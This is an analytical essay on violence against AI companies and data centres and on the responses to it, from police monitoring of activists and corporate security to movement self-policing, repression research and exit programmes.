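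Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that armed radicals had no consistent overall effect on the peaceful campaigns alongside them. But violence tended to reduce the number of people who took part, which matters a great deal if campaigns succeed because of their size.

The biggest problem with applying the rule to AI campaigns is that a ban on superintelligence isn't a revolution. A president who loses the army has to leave office, but Congress can ignore a very large march. Polls suggest that between 15 and 26 million Americans joined the protests after a policeman murdered George Floyd in 2020, though fewer took part on any single day because the protests lasted for weeks. Congress still didn't pass the police reforms that many of the protesters wanted.

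### What could carry over to AI

The finding that people view moderates more favorably when they see a more disruptive group probably applies to AI as much as to animal rights, because it depends on how people compare things. But people have to know that both groups exist. Half of people in Britain already supported Friends of the Earth, whereas few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and the similar names make the two easy to confuse. If people have heard of neither, a blockade is more likely to shape their idea of the whole movement.

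Attention may help AI campaigners more than it helped Just Stop Oil. Most Americans already share some of the campaigners' worries but rank other issues higher, so campaigners need to make people care more but don't have to change many minds. Lawful protest also brings some attention. According to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, hundreds marched outside the offices of AI companies in early 2026, partly over military contracts.

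The experiments used accounts of property damage and blocked roads, so their results may not apply to attempted murder, such as firebombing a house. Wasow's work suggests that violence makes the public and politicians think about order instead of the cause. A moderate group might still look better beside an attacker, but it would be seeking the attention of officials who were busy with security.

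### Police and "anti-tech extremism"

American police had begun to worry about attacks on data centres before the firebomb. In a December alert, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which the Philadelphia police host, warned that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. The Intercept first reported on the alert, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed the document. An Inquirer columnist compared the monitoring of activists' posts with police spying on civil rights marchers.

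The centre is one of about 80 fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from such centres, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes them as a shift in focus towards "anti-technology extremists". In one document, a New York bureau predicted that within five years AI could "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest". Tom's Hardware noted that a report seemed to group different ideologies, ordinary concerns and online trolling together.

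The civil-liberties objection is partly about that category. Someone worried about her electricity bill, someone who fears extinction and an anarchist planning arson could all oppose data centres, but only the last concerns counterterrorism officers. The objection is also about what officers look for. Attack of the Fanboy reported that a fusion centre in Northern Virginia has listed photography, observation and implied threats as suspicious. Implied threats are worth looking into, but residents photograph building sites all the time, often because a planning board asks them for evidence.

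Police have already grouped together lawful and unlawful opposition to another technology. Briefings that 404 Media obtained about Flock's automatic number-plate cameras cover vandalism of the cameras but also include warnings to officers about a "National Week of Action" made up largely of public meetings and protests.

The agencies have good reason to warn data centre guards about possible attacks, since people have attacked such places. The reporting mostly covers what officers wrote, with much less on what they did to anyone. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) classes the matter as a hazard because the coverage reports no actual harm. Past practice explains why activists aren't reassured. In the 1960s the FBI, which also described its work as protecting the country, bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous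 letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

### Company security

AI companies have reason to protect their staff. Someone has thrown a firebomb at one chief executive's home, and Meta was already spending more than $20 million a year on Zuckerberg's security. People disagree about how far beyond guards and cameras the companies should go.

On 9 September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists opposed to rapid AI development, with a "pre-crime" approach that tried to predict incidents. Much of his evidence came from a job advertisement and a podcast. The advertisement sought a specialist to investigate threats including "terrorism, crime, activism". In the podcast, one of Anthropic's security managers recalled an executive's trip to a city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company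 that sells alerts about unfolding events, gave the manager's team an hour's warning that the organizers had moved the start forward, and the team sent the executive to the hotel's service entrance.

Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but it responded after publication. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera* (roughly, "Anthropic in the storm"), the company denied building a predictive system to watch activists or ever saying it was. It called the work ordinary physical security and said activism was one of many risks such a team follows. It didn't dispute the advertisement's wording.

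Neither account is entirely convincing. A security manager did say in the podcast that the goal was "predictive and preventative threat engagement", so Boguslaw didn't invent the word. But the manager was talking about threats, and nothing Boguslaw quotes shows that Anthropic keeps files on people who have only demonstrated. Taking an executive through a side door doesn't stop anyone from protesting. The advertisement is more troubling, because it lists activism among dangers without saying that most activism is lawful and harmless.

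The San Francisco Standard reported that a man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but refused to show them the messages. Police didn't arrest the man, who told the Standard he had been joking. Accounts of the date conflict. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts the report to police in the previous year, while Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* dates the messages to 14 August and the report to five days later.

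Reporting a message like that seems right, since it names a weapon and a target. Withholding the text is harder to defend. It may protect users' privacy in general, but here it meant that the police couldn't check the accusation and the man couldn't show that the message was a joke in context.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, because it could face serious liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. He also thinks AI companies will report too many people as the companies become more hated. For example, if missing a real attacker would cost a company $100 million and a needless report would cost it $1,000 in staff time, it would save money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. This calculation leaves out the fright of innocent people who find police at their door.

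Guarding executives can also shift attacks to other people. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of other kinds. Fortifying embassies was likewise associated with more assassinations of officials outside them. An attacker who can't get near Altman might choose a junior engineer or an unguarded city councillor like Ron Gibson. A company can therefore make its own staff safer without reducing total attacks by as much, though this isn't an argument for leaving Altman unprotected.

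### What movements can do about their own members

In an emergency, a movement can act as Stop AI did when it expelled Kirchner, told the police and warned the companies. A written rule against violence makes this easier, because members have already agreed to it and can't so easily treat an expulsion as a personal quarrel. The rule also helps outsiders distinguish the group from an attacker, which they must do if moderates are to benefit from the contrast.

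Much of a movement's discussion now takes place on chat servers, where moderators can delete posts and warn or remove their authors. Research on Reddit gives some idea of how well this works. In 2015 the site banned two large forums for harassment, one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many of the forums' users left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%.

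Some banned users go somewhere else. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two Reddit communities, one of Trump supporters and one of "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sex), to sites of their own. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved grew more hostile. For a small AI group, this suggests removing people who call for violence but not everyone who says something bleak, because a frightened 19-year-old who writes that everyone is going to die may need a reply more than a ban.

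Research on lone attackers suggests that friends are often the first to notice that someone is planning violence, but they are reluctant to report him. Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans (2016) found that people feared damaging the friendship or getting their friend into trouble. A movement could make reporting easier by naming two trusted members whom anyone can approach in confidence, and agreeing in advance what they would take to the police. This wouldn't help with an attacker who never joined any group.

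Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, wants the leaders of AI companies to moderate their rhetoric too, since they have issued some of the most alarming warnings.

### What research suggests about repression

Police can stop a particular attacker by arresting him, but it is much less certain that harsh measures against a wider group reduce violence. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of attacks. Overall, they found more support for the idea that such measures provoke a backlash.

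Internment is the best-known example. In August 1971 soldiers arrested more than 300 men in a single morning and held many without trial. The intelligence was poor, so they arrested people who had no link to the Irish Republican Army and missed many who had one. Violence rose sharply afterwards.

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) studied Israeli policy towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 and found that repressive acts either had no effect on terrorism or were followed by more of it, while conciliatory acts were generally followed by less. The timing may mislead, because governments choose when to act and might make concessions when violence is already fading. Both conflicts involved large communities with armed organizations and long memories of injustice. People who fear AI don't form such a community, so a backlash among them would probably be smaller, though Lubrano may still be right that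 some would take police attention as proof of what they already believed.

### Giving people a way to be heard

In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026), a fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues that a purely national-security approach would be a mistake. She wants politicians to respond to public worries about AI and police to focus narrowly on signs of violent intent. She notes that 14 states were considering moratoriums on data centres while they studied the local effects, and thinks the moratoriums might relieve some of the pressure.

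A study by Quan Li (2005) of about 119 countries from 1975 to 1997 offers some support. Countries where more people took part in democratic politics had less international terrorism. But countries whose governments faced stronger checks had more of it, perhaps because such governments can't act as freely against suspects. Democracy seems to reduce international terrorism in some ways and increase it in others, and comparisons between countries can reveal little about a planning dispute in Indianapolis.

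Officials also worry that concessions reward violence. If Indianapolis had dropped its data centre the week after someone shot at Gibson's house, people elsewhere might have copied the attack. The city could avoid this by keeping to the hearings and deadlines it had already announced, and by basing its decision on the evidence that lawful objectors gave. Rejecting their case because of a stranger's attack would be equally wrong.

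A hearing about a data centre won't satisfy someone who fears extinction. They would need an open channel that offers something like the proposed federal ban or the companies' promise of outside evaluators, and they would have to believe it could succeed in time.

### Helping people leave

Several countries have programmes to help people leave extremist groups. A former police detective and a former neo-Nazi leader founded EXIT-Germany in 2000 to help people leave the far right. It finds them housing, work and protection from old comrades, and talks through their beliefs with them. It reports that about 3% of participants go back.

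This result may overstate the programme's effect, because the participants had asked for help and many had probably already decided to leave. If 5% of such people would have gone back without the programme, it kept two in every hundred from doing so, but if 40% would have, it kept back 37. Nobody knows which is closer because there is no comparison group, and creating one by turning away half of the people who ask for help would be hard to justify.

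The model fits the Zizians fairly well, since they lived together and some had cut off their families. It fits a lone 20-year-old less well, because he has no group to leave. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre may be a better model for him. Since 2006 its police officers and mental health staff have assessed people who send obsessive or threatening messages to politicians and the royal family. Of 100 serious early cases, 86 involved a psychotic illness, and most of those people went into hospital or got treatment at home. These figures don't prove that the centre prevented any attacks, and few people who fear AI are psychotic. But a centre like this gives someone worried about a friend a better option than saying nothing or setting off an armed police raid.

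### Protecting people without treating critics as suspects

The case for security measures is strong. People have attacked homes and power cables, several AI executives have received threats, and an attack that kills even one person does irreparable harm. Guards, locked doors and an investigation of every specific threat burden lawful critics very little. A company that ignored a message about a rifle would deserve blame if the sender then used the rifle.

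Collecting information on everyone who opposes AI is much harder to justify. So few critics are attackers that almost everyone on such a list would be there by mistake. People also behave differently when they think they are being watched. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by roughly 20%, according to a 2016 study by Jonathon Penney, although reading them was legal. If residents stop attending meetings about a data centre because police are filming, the council hears fewer complaints and the residents lose a peaceful way to object.

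Officers and security teams can avoid most of this by opening a file only when someone has threatened a person, tried to get a weapon for an attack or looked for a way past the guards. They could delete the file after a fixed period if nothing comes of it, and let an outside body check that they have. They would miss an attacker who gave no sign of his plans, but they would be unlikely to find him by listing everyone who had ever been to a protest either.
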